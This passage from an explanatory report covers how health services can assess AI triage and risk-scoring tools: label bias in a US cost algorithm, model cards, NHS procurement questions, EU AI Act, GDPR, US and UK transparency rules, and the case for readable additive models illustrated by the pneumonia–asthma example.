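She could also have asked whether patients with similar scores were equally sick across ethnic groups. To find out, an analyst takes patients with similar scores, separates them by ethnicity and compares their health, for instance by counting long-term illnesses or cases of uncontrolled blood pressure. The analyst needs the scores and the medical records, but not access to the model's inner workings. The comparison has to use a measure of health other than the label, because comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed a difference in health.

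Finding the cause of a disparity takes more disclosure than detecting it. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outside researchers can document disparities in commercial algorithms, but can only guess at their causes without knowing what the algorithms were built to predict. A sentence naming that prediction target, known as the label, is more useful to a buyer than a file containing every weight in the model.

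Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients and then worked with the researchers on alternative labels. A label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's national data make it unlikely that the fault was confined to that centre, but they do not show how common it is in other products. The article also suggests that data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians may each have lacked the knowledge to spot the problem. It does not list managers, but they are well placed to ask about the label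 before anyone uses the tool.

### Other labels and extra inputs

The NHS does not bill patients for most care, so cost may follow need more closely in England. Other labels have similar weaknesses. A hospital admission depends partly on the doctor and on whether a bed is free. A label based on moves to intensive care leaves out patients who needed a place there and did not get one. A label based on staff triage decisions, like the one planned for the new Patchs models, reproduces the staff's oversights.

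Extra inputs can make a poor label more harmful, though a supplier may present a large number of them as a strength. Suppose two patients each visited their GP six times last year. One lives next door to the surgery and the other lives an hour away by bus. The patient who lives further away is likely to be the sicker of the two, because she probably had to feel worse before making each trip. But the patient next door will probably visit more often next year, so a model that predicts visits would become more accurate if it used distance, and its scores would become a worse guide to who is ill.

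*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that leaving out an input will generally improve predictions of the outcome people care about if, with the other inputs held fixed, that input rises with the label but falls with the outcome, or the reverse. Developers rarely have a direct record of that outcome, so they often have to rely on assumptions they cannot verify, but a buyer can at least ask what those assumptions are.

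Checking the label need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels, using records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. It reports that this sample was enough to identify the label that minimised the bias. A supplier with hundreds of thousands of records has little reason not to make a similar comparison.

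### What belongs in a model card

A model card is a short document that describes a model for people who did not build it. A good one would have named the cost label on its first page. Five entries matter most to a manager:

- **Intended use.** This covers the patients, setting and decision for which the supplier built the tool, and the patients who should not receive a score. The warning against using NEWS2 in pregnancy would belong here.
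- **Label.** The card should give the exact recorded event and time period, such as "death or intensive care within 72 hours". "Clinical risk" is too vague.
- **Training population.** The manager can compare these patients with her own. The Luzhou results, for instance, may not apply to a centre that sends most people home.
- **Results by group.** These should show how many urgent patients the tool caught and missed among, for example, older people or each ethnic group.
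- **Version.** The results apply to the version that the supplier tested, which may not be the one on sale.

A manager can read results by group without statistical training if the supplier gives counts. Joshi and Cushnan tell buyers to expect a table of correct and incorrect predictions. In their example of 10,000 patients, the tool catches 97 of the 100 positive cases and raises 210 false alarms. A similar table for each group would show the manager which patients the tool fails most often, provided the label is sound.

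A supplier can call a document a model card and still leave out the entries a manager most needs. The public descriptions of Smart Triage and Patchs have similar gaps. Noticing a gap is still useful, because the manager can ask the supplier to fill it before the bids are scored.

She can also ask for longer documents. Joshi and Cushnan list several that suppliers of health software should have under NHS safety standards. One is a hazard log, which records the ways the software could harm patients and what the supplier has done about each. A non-technical manager may find this the most readable document, because she needs no statistics to judge an entry such as "patient describes chest pain in a language the software does not recognise". If the log for a tool that sorts emergencies lists only a few hazards, the supplier probably hasn't searched for them thoroughly.

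### What NHS buying guidance asks for

In their 2020 guide for NHSX, then the health service's technology unit, Joshi and Cushnan told buyers to check whether a trained user and a patient could both understand an explanation of the model's predictions. The American cost algorithm could have passed this test. An explanation such as "You have been in hospital three times this year" is easy to understand and may well correctly explain why a score is high.

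The guide also told buyers to look at the model's "target prediction", but the test was whether the output supported practical action. Staff could act on the cost score by offering help to the patients at the top of the list, so the algorithm would have passed that test too. Joshi and Cushnan's warning about technical tools that measure how explainable a black box is, which they called "experimental" and advised buyers to assess with an expert, has held up better.

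*Value based procurement national standard guidance for medical technology* (Department of Health and Social Care, June 2026) sets out standard questions for scoring bids for medical devices, including AI products. None asks how a product reaches its output. The most relevant question, on health inequalities, asks for data on performance by ethnicity, age, gender and socioeconomic status, but buyers can leave it out.

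A supplier of the cost algorithm could have answered that question well by showing that the algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. A buyer who asks the question should therefore also ask for performance measured against illness as well as against the label.

A low price can also outweigh a poor answer. DHSC lets buyers give up to 40% of the marks to whole life cost, the total cost of owning the product. At the full 40%, the cheapest bidder gets 40 points and a bidder who costs 25% more gets 32. Suppose the inequalities question carries 10% and evaluators convert marks out of five into points in proportion, so an outstanding answer earns 10 points and a poor one earns 4. If the cheapest bidder gives the poor answer, the other bidder gives the outstanding one, and the bids are otherwise equal, the cheapest bidder wins by 2 points despite its poor evidence on which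 patients its product fails.

Buyers can add their own requirements to the specification, and DHSC's questions include one asking suppliers to confirm in writing that they meet each requirement. Almost any supplier would answer yes to "the tool must be explainable", but would have to give a substantive answer to "state the label, and describe patients for whom it differs from clinical need".

Many NHS organisations buy through frameworks, which are lists of approved suppliers that save each buyer from running a full tender. NHS Shared Business Services launched one for AI in May 2026. Digital Health News' *NHS SBS launches £900m healthcare AI solutions framework* (2026) reports that it will run from May 2027 to May 2035 and cover eight product categories, including predictive analytics.

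Neither the public description, NHS Shared Business Services' *Healthcare AI Solutions* (2026), nor the planning notice, NHS Shared Business Services' *Healthcare AI Solutions (SBS10523)* (2025), mentions explanations. The public description calls for products that are "safe, interoperable, and tailored" to health priorities. The detailed tender documents are on a supplier portal, so the public notices do not settle whether bidders have to explain their tools. BritiAI's *Healthcare AI Solutions ITT Mapping* (2026) contains one prospective bidder's guesses at the requirements in the full documents, which include safety, security and data protection but not explanation.

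The planning notice put software that predicts hospital admissions in the same category as software that estimates future healthcare costs. A finance department has good reason to forecast costs, but a service that used those forecasts to choose patients for extra help could repeat the American mistake. The risk is probably greatest in population health management, where software helps services find patients before they become seriously ill. NHS Shared Business Services' *Population Health Management (SBS10511)* describes a separate framework for such products and says they can help to address health inequalities, so the choice of label is especially important.

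According to Digital Health News, organisations using the AI framework will be able to hold a small competition or award a contract directly. A direct award leaves the manager without rival bids to compare, so she depends more on her own questions.

NHS England gathered information from suppliers of the skin-lesion tools until 27 February 2026 and estimated that a tender notice would follow in January 2027. The label will matter for these tools too, because it could be a biopsy result or only a dermatologist's opinion of a photograph.

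### Questions a buyer can judge without technical training

Good answers usually contain something the manager can check, such as a number, a date, a named hospital or an exception. A precise answer can still be false, so she should also ask for the document behind it. The answers in this table are invented:

| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the model predict, and when does that differ from how ill a patient is? | "Death or intensive care within 72 hours. It undercounts frail patients whom doctors chose not to send to intensive care." | "It predicts overall clinical risk from more than 400 data points." |
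| At the threshold we would use, how many urgent patients does it miss, and how many false alarms would we get? | "It missed 12 of every 100 urgent patients in testing. With your numbers, expect about 30 false alarms a day." | "Our AUC is 0.94, which is among the best on the market." |
| How ill were patients with the same score in each ethnic, age and sex group? | "Among patients scoring 20–30%, women had more untreated heart failure than men. Here are the figures, and here is what we changed." | "The model does not use ethnicity or sex, so it cannot discriminate." |
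| Which patients should not get a score? | "Children under 16 and pregnant women. The software withholds the score and tells staff to assess them in person." | "It suits all patients, and the clinician always has the final say." |
| Can you show us three urgent patients it missed, and what the screen displayed? | "This man had sepsis and scored 4%. The screen listed his normal temperature as the main reason." | "We can show you how it caught a rare case that two doctors had missed." |
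| Who has tested it independently, and whom can we phone? | "A university team tested it at two hospitals. One has since stopped using it, and its lead nurse has agreed to tell you why." | "More than 50 NHS organisations trust our technology." |
| Do these results come from the version we would receive? | "They come from version 3.2. You would get 3.4, so we repeated the test in June, and it missed slightly more patients over 80." | "Our AI is always learning, so you will get something even better." |

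## What laws and official guidance require

The manager in the previous section depended on suppliers' willingness to answer her questions. Lawmakers have made answering some of those questions a legal duty and have given patients a few rights. The rules differ in who must inform whom, and several of the most important do not apply yet.

### Which triage tools the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. It calls the supplier of a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, the "deployer". A triage tool can be high-risk because of its purpose or because it is a medical device.

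artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* sets out the high-risk purposes. Point 5(d) covers software that classifies emergency calls or dispatches ambulances, and also "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that ranks arrivals in an emergency department clearly belongs there. A tool that sorts a GP surgery's inbox is harder to place, because most of the requests are not emergencies, although suppliers advertise the ability to find the few that are.

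Point 5(a) covers tools that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for services, including healthcare. In an example from the European Commission, software that suggests invitations to breast screening is high-risk if it also checks who is eligible. Software that only identifies people in need of preventive care falls outside point 5(a), as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise them. A public body that used a tool like the American cost algorithm to choose patients for extra help would probably fail that condition.

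The boundaries of the high-risk category are not settled. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) in May, and Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, still described the guidance as a draft in mid-August. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that under the draft, a whole system is high-risk if any one module has a purpose listed in Annex III. A supplier that bundled emergency triage with appointment booking therefore could not limit its duties to the triage part.

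Suppliers of listed systems can declare that their system poses no significant risk, as long as they document the assessment and register the system. Triage suppliers will rarely be able to do this, because the Act doesn't allow it for systems that profile people, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's health.

An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is itself a product covered by certain EU safety laws and needs an outside body to assess it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A skin-lesion classifier is therefore likely to be high-risk even if none of its referrals is an emergency. Lawmakers took machinery out of this regime in 2026, but medical devices remain in it, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level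 applies as of 2 August 2026*.

A tool can also be opaque without being AI. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not cover the first section's hypothetical secret NEWS2 chart on a private server. Its users would then have no right under the Act to see the chart's seven rows of points. Larger rule-based systems are less certain to be excluded, because a list of AI technologies that lawmakers added in 2026 includes "expert and knowledge-based systems".

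### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Tool | Start of the supplier's and hospital's main duties |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its purpose, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
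| High-risk as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| On the market before the relevant date | When its design changes significantly |
| On the market before that date and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Emergency triage software is often also a medical device, so both of the first two rows apply to it. Under the Omnibus, the supplier follows the assessment procedure for devices. The Omnibus does not settle which date applies, so the earlier one is the safer assumption.

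The rule in the third row benefits suppliers. A supplier that has lawfully sold a single copy of a tool before the deadline can keep selling that model without new obligations as long as the design doesn't change. A supplier that launches a triage tool in November 2027 could still be selling it to private hospitals years later without the information the Act requires. The rule could also discourage improvements, because a supplier that discovers its model misses too many older patients may hesitate to rebuild it if the new version would trigger every duty at once.

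Medical devices may face lighter rules under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the matching duties in the Act. It can limit duties such as those on instructions for use and human oversight, but not the patient's right to an explanation.

The Act does not bind NHS organisations in England. But many suppliers will want to sell in both the EU and England, and an English manager can ask for the document a supplier has prepared for its EU customers.

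### What the supplier must tell the hospital

The European Commission's *Article 13* comes closest to requiring a model card by law. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health or fundamental rights. They must also describe any changes the supplier has planned, the measures for human oversight, and maintenance, including software updates.

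Other items are conditional. The supplier must report performance for specific groups of people and describe the training data only "when appropriate". "Where applicable", it must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. A supplier whose tool produces feature attributions therefore has to describe them, but this wording does not oblige a supplier to build an explanation feature.

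The general duty does not necessarily fill the gap. A hospital can't interpret a bare number, but instructions can make the number interpretable without giving reasons for it. In an invented example, the instructions read, "Of every 100 patients who scored between 20% and 30%, 24 needed intensive care or died within 72 hours. We did not test the tool on pregnant women." A nurse who reads this would know what a score of 25% means and when to distrust it, but not why her patient scored 25%.

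This reading fits the rule's stated purpose, which concerns the tool in general. According to the Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, deployers should be able to understand how a system works, evaluate its functionality and understand its strengths and limitations.

For the manager, Article 13 would be an improvement on a white paper, since it requires a supplier to disclose limitations it might prefer to leave out. Its biggest omission is that it does not expressly require the instructions to name the label. The Act does require the supplier to state what the system is designed to optimise for, but in the technical documentation, which the supplier prepares for regulators and assessment bodies. A public body that enforces equality law can also request that documentation through the regulator. The hospital has no such right, so its manager should still ask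 about the label in her tender.

Suppose the supplier of the American cost algorithm had to write these instructions. It could state the algorithm's purpose as "identifying patients with complex needs" without mentioning cost. If it knew that equally ill Black and white patients received different scores, it would have to disclose this as a risk to fundamental rights. If nobody had checked, its duty to disclose would depend on whether the risk was foreseeable.

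A triage supplier may lack information, for instance because its tool runs on another company's language model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs in order to comply. After the Omnibus, breaking that duty can lead to a fine.

### What the hospital must do with it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The requirement for correct interpretation takes into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", but it does not require an explanation for each score.

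They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A training slide and an on-screen warning might satisfy this requirement without changing what staff do. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, most of the harm from a biased model remained even when heat maps showed its fault. A supplier could offer better evidence by measuring how often staff override the tool when it is wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the ability to override decisions when necessary among the article's key requirements.

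The hospital has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the tool works. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the supplier and the regulator and suspend the tool. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A public authority must not use a tool that it finds is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems.

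For clinicians, the most useful of these words may be "authority" and "support". A nurse has little authority if her manager criticises her whenever she overrides the software, however well she understands the software. A hospital could show that it complies by giving her time to examine patients herself and by recording overrides without treating them as errors.

Two provisions already apply. The first requires suppliers and hospitals to take measures to support staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus removed the duty to ensure a sufficient level of it. The second, in the Omnibus, lets hospitals process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The provision does not oblige anyone to compare how ill patients with the same score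 are in each ethnic group, but it helps a manager who wants to do so and whose legal department has told her she cannot use the data.

### What the hospital must tell the patient

Once the postponed duties take effect, a hospital that uses a listed system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people it is doing so. The duty is only to notify, so a line on a registration form might satisfy it. But without that notice, patients may not know that software sorted their requests, and so would have no reason to ask how.

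If a patient asks, *Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the hospital based the decision on the tool's output and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can cover one made by a nurse who followed a score.

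Here is an invented answer that might satisfy the article:

> The software placed your request in the routine category. A receptionist saw your message and the category, and accepted the category without consulting a doctor. The main facts were that you described indigestion, reported no chest pain and gave your age as 46.

The letter explains how people used the software, and the practice could write most of it from its own records. It does not explain how the model classified "indigestion" as "routine". The article requires an explanation of the decision's main elements, but it is unclear how much of the model's working this covers when the receptionist simply accepted the output. A judge could reasonably hold that, in that case, the only reasons for the decision were the model's.

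Article 86 of the AI Act has two large gaps, one in coverage and one in timing. It covers only systems with a purpose listed in the Act. If a classifier that rates a mole harmless is high-risk only as a medical device, the patient may have no right to an explanation under the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement is limited to Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before suppliers of emergency triage tools must provide the instructions that would help a hospital give an explanation.

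Patients may not yet be able to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Under the transitional rule, the Act applies to hospitals and other operators of high-risk systems sold before the deadline only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this suspends Article 86 for the triage tools now in use. A court could decide that the rule was meant only for the postponed duties, but the wording favours the hospital.

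### Data protection law and the score that others rely on

Patients in the EU have older rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018, it has applied to whoever decides why and how to use personal data, which in triage is usually the hospital. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include explicit consent and are narrower for health data. Where the GDPR allows such a decision, the patient can generally ask for human intervention and contest it. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

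The word "solely" seems to exclude most triage, because a nurse or receptionist normally makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that less certain in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had produced a credit score, and a lender had refused a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA had not refused the loan and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

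The same reasoning could apply to triage. If receptionists accept the software's category for nearly every request, a patient could argue that the software made the decision. The judgment was about lending, so a court would have to agree to extend it to triage. The argument that a person made the decision is also much stronger when a nurse examines each patient than when the nurse only clicks "confirm". The hospital's override records would be good evidence for either side.

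The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

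The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a triage tool, the explanation might be, "If you had reported chest pain, the software would have marked your request as urgent." A hospital can produce this sentence by changing one answer and rerunning the model, which makes it easier to verify than a SHAP chart. The sentence describes only the change the hospital tested, though that may well be the one that matters to the patient.

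The same judgment dealt with trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosure would reveal a business secret, and the Court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' rights and decides how much the person may see. A supplier can still keep its source code from a patient, but it cannot avoid this review by calling the information proprietary.

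The AI Act has its own trade-secret clause. In the version in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, it protects secrets when one company must pass documentation to another that takes over as provider, or when the maker of an ordinary product becomes the provider of the AI inside it. The clause does not give suppliers a general excuse for omitting limitations from the instructions for use.

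EU lawmakers may still change the GDPR. White & Case noted after the Omnibus came into force that proposed amendments were still under negotiation.

### The American test: can a professional review the basis?

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a tool can depend on whether the tool explains its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

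Many triage tools cannot use the exemption. It excludes software that analyses medical images, such as skin-lesion classifiers, and it covers only software for health professionals, which rules out symptom checkers for patients. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, also treats time-critical decisions, which include much of emergency triage, as a poor fit because the clinician may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation before acting.

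That position recognises that a nurse with patients waiting has little time. It also removes a bad incentive for suppliers, because if any displayed reason were enough, they could add a row of coloured bars and avoid a review of whether the tool worked.

For tools that might still qualify, the guidance recommends describing in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of testing. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. A points score such as NEWS2 could easily meet this standard, because the nurse can redo the sum. It is harder to meet with attributions, because she can check the heart rate but not the points attributed to it, so her review hardly seems independent.

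A separate federal rule, written with buyers in mind, covers predictive tools supplied with electronic health record software. Since January 2025, companies that want federal certification for this software have had to give users "source attributes" for any such tools. These include the intended use, uses to avoid, the training data, and whether anyone has validated the tool externally. The list resembles the model card in the previous section and does not explain individual scores.

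In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement to reduce the burden on developers. A hospital should check the current federal regulations before relying on the rule. It can also copy the list into its contract, which would oblige the supplier to provide the information whether or not the proposal is adopted.

### The British patchwork

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Triage software with a medical purpose is a medical device under regulations from 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces in Great Britain. The manufacturer must supply instructions that cover the device's purpose and how to use it safely. These requirements, which date back to a 1993 European directive, do not oblige the manufacturer to give clinicians the reason for an individual output.

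Manufacturers can currently place some software in the lowest risk class and declare its compliance themselves. The MHRA's planned reforms would move more software into classes that need an outside assessment. This would probably help managers more than an on-screen explanation, because someone independent would have examined the supplier's evidence. Until then, managers should ask which class a product is in and who, if anyone, has checked it.

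The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK GDPR's rule on automated decisions from February 2026. The new restrictions apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation making such a decision must give people information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter when the decision uses health data, as triage does. People also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

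Pre-filled screens may not meet this test. If a receptionist confirms 300 of the software's categories in a morning, at about 20 seconds each, a patient could fairly doubt that the receptionist's involvement was meaningful. A reason on the screen helps the practice's case only if the receptionist has the time and knowledge to disagree with it. The NHS App tool raises the question more directly when it sends somebody to a pharmacy and no member of staff sees the request. The answer would depend partly on whether the advice counts as a significant decision, which is easier to argue if it prevents the patient from getting an appointment than if the patient can ignore it.

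British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account but do not have to follow them, because both came after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has published guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. The guidance describes six kinds of explanation, which cover the rationale for the decision, who is responsible, what data went in, fairness, safety and performance, and the likely impact. It sets out good practice rather than a separate legal duty, and the regulator put it under review after the 2025 Act. The list is useful to a hospital drafting a reply to a patient, because the hospital can answer most of the headings well even when it can say little about the rationale.

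NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a standard questionnaire for suppliers. It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. An opaque tool can pass if its supplier has the right documents.

### Information about the tool, and reasons for a score

Taken together, the rules ask for much more about tools than about individual scores:

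| Rule | Who informs whom | About the tool | About one patient's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supplier to hospital | Purpose, accuracy, risks, oversight | How to interpret it; a description of any explanation feature |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital to patient | That the tool is in use | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital to patient | Its role in the decision | Main elements of the decision |
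| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Hospital, in most cases, to patient | Logic and likely consequences | How it used the patient's data, if the decision counts as automated |
| US device exemption | Supplier to clinician | Logic, data and testing | Basis for the recommendation |
| US source attributes | Records company to users | Purpose, training data, validation | Nothing |
| UK automated-decision rules | Hospital or practice to patient | Logic involved | Information about the decision and a way to contest it |
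| NHS assessment criteria | Supplier to buyer | Safety, security, usability | Nothing |

This emphasis suits managers, whose questions are mostly about the tool. Clinicians get less. The rule that helps them most is the condition attached to the American exemption, which suppliers can avoid by accepting regulation as a device.

None of the rules guarantees that a stated reason is faithful. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment comes closest, because it requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", not just a plausible account. A hospital that sent a patient a language model's justification of another model's score would have trouble meeting that standard. But the Court prescribed no test, and most patients could not tell a faithful account from an invented one. The AI Act requires instructions for use to be "correct", so a hospital can demand a correction if a supplier's instructions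 wrongly present the SHAP value for heart rate as the amount by which the score would fall if the heart rate were normal.

Lawmakers could require suppliers to test whether their tools' explanations are faithful, and the tests in the earlier sections would be a start for heat maps and written reasons. A general guarantee of faithfulness would be much harder to write, because a supplier can pass one test and fail another, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some failures are unavoidable for attributions like SHAP.

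### What a patient can do with an explanation

A right to an explanation has some value for patients. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation, argues that people who do not know why a decision was taken cannot challenge it when it is unfair or wrong, and that organisations using AI then escape scrutiny. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* likewise describes the explanation under Article 86 as a foundation for exercising other rights. On this view, an explanation must give the patient something she can dispute, even if she does not understand the model.

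In the invented letter about indigestion, for example, the patient reads that she "reported no chest pain", but she remembers typing that she had a tight feeling across her chest. She has found an error without knowing anything about the model's weights. She can ask the practice to correct the record and review the decision, and she can attach a copy of her message to a complaint. She also learns from the letter that no doctor saw her request, which may be the more serious failing.

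An explanation of this kind only has to be accurate about the inputs and what people did, both of which the hospital can check in its logs. Describing the model accurately matters more if the inputs were right but the patient believes the software weighed them badly. She then needs to know how different inputs would have changed the result, as the Court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. For example, if the hospital reruns her request with her age changed from 46 to 66 and the category goes from routine to urgent, she and her lawyer can dispute how the software weighed her age.

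A hospital normally has a month to answer a GDPR request for the logic involved in a decision, but an urgent patient needs a decision within minutes. While she is still at the desk, asking to see a nurse will help her more. The right to this information is more useful for lasting decisions, such as a place on a waiting list or in a programme of extra help, where a correction can still change her care. After an emergency, it mainly serves complaints and legal claims. If she waits too long, the logs may be gone, because the AI Act lets a hospital delete them after six months unless another law requires it to keep them.

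Article 86 may also add little for people who already have the GDPR right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on public values in the algorithmic society, raised this doubt in an analysis published shortly before the AI Act was adopted, but concluded that the new right could still be useful. The extra coverage could be substantial in triage, where a nurse or receptionist is usually involved, because the patient would not have to prove that the decision was solely automated.

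Explanations given to individual patients can also, when compared, expose faults that no single patient could prove. One letter stating that the software recorded "no chest pain" looks like a typing error. If a patients' organisation collects twelve such letters from people who described their pain in Polish, the practice can reproduce the fault and report it to the supplier.

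## Whether to read the model, explain it or rely on evidence that it works

The laws in the previous section require suppliers and hospitals to disclose certain facts about a black box, but a health service still has to decide whether to use one. Some researchers think it should choose a model that people can read. Others would accept a black box if there is good evidence that it works, and regard explanations as a distraction. A third view is that partial explanations are worth having for limited purposes.

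### The case for a model people can read

The best-known argument for readable models is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. Her argument, which Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, defends with reservations, has three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the black box and could replace it.
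2. When a decision has serious consequences, an unfaithful explanation can mislead the people who rely on it.
3. A readable model can often predict about as well as a black box, if developers choose the inputs carefully and use good data.

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. The first premise, that an explanation summarises a model incompletely, is hard to dispute, but an incomplete summary can still be useful, as a map is. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that readable models are not much less accurate than opaque ones. If they were much less accurate, choosing one would mean missing more urgent patients.

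The readable model with the best claim to match a black box is the generalised additive model, which statisticians invented in the 1980s. It has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Here $p$ is the patient's risk, $\beta_0$ is a starting value and each $f$ is a curve for one input, such as pulse. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a way of writing risk that lets the inputs' contributions be added together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Unlike a straight line, a curve can show that very slow and very fast pulses are both dangerous.

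One common method starts with a flat curve for each input. The algorithm adjusts one curve slightly to reduce the model's errors, moves on to the next, and repeats this cycle many times. Each step adjusts the curve for a single input, so the finished model is a set of graphs that a clinician can inspect one by one. If a combination of two inputs matters, such as a fast pulse in an older patient, developers can add a two-way table for that pair.

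To score a patient, the software reads each curve at her value and adds up the results. In this invented example the starting value is −3, which corresponds to a risk of 5%:

| Finding | Contribution to log-odds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse 110 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Aged 80 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation 93% | 0.7 | 2 |
| Total | 2.4 | 6 |

The sum is −3 + 2.4 = −0.6, which corresponds to a risk of 35%. The last column shows the model as a points score. The developer divides each contribution by 0.4, rounds the result to a whole number and prints a chart showing the risk for each total.

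If the pulse turns out to be normal, the nurse can subtract everything it contributed. The full model then gives a risk of 18%, and the points score, now 4, gives 20%. She could not safely do the same with SHAP values from a black box.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The most famous case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s research project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. Low-risk patients could then take antibiotics at home, while high-risk patients could go into hospital. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the project, recalls in a set of slides that neural networks were the most accurate method, but the team judged them unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

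The team was worried by the output of another method, a program that expresses what it learns as rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Doctors considered patients with both asthma and pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. Their good survival rate was a result of this care, but a tool trained on the records would have classed them as low-risk and sent them home without it.

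The neural networks had been trained on similar records, so they had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could read them to find out what other patterns they contained.

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, studied pneumonia again using a readable model. A talk abstract about this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that an additive model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. The model also showed the asthma effect openly. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that histories of chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. The reason was probably similar, since doctors tend to act quickly when such patients fall ill.

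Caruana adds that the model would suit a health insurer as it is, but needs repair before anyone uses it to guide treatment. It predicts who will die given the care that patients now receive, which is what an insurer wants to know, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without that care.

With an additive model, developers can make that repair by changing the contribution of asthma. They cannot estimate the new value from the records, which contain few patients with asthma who went without prompt treatment, so clinicians have to supply it from judgement. Deleting asthma from the inputs might fail, because another input, such as an inhaler prescription, could still identify the same patients.

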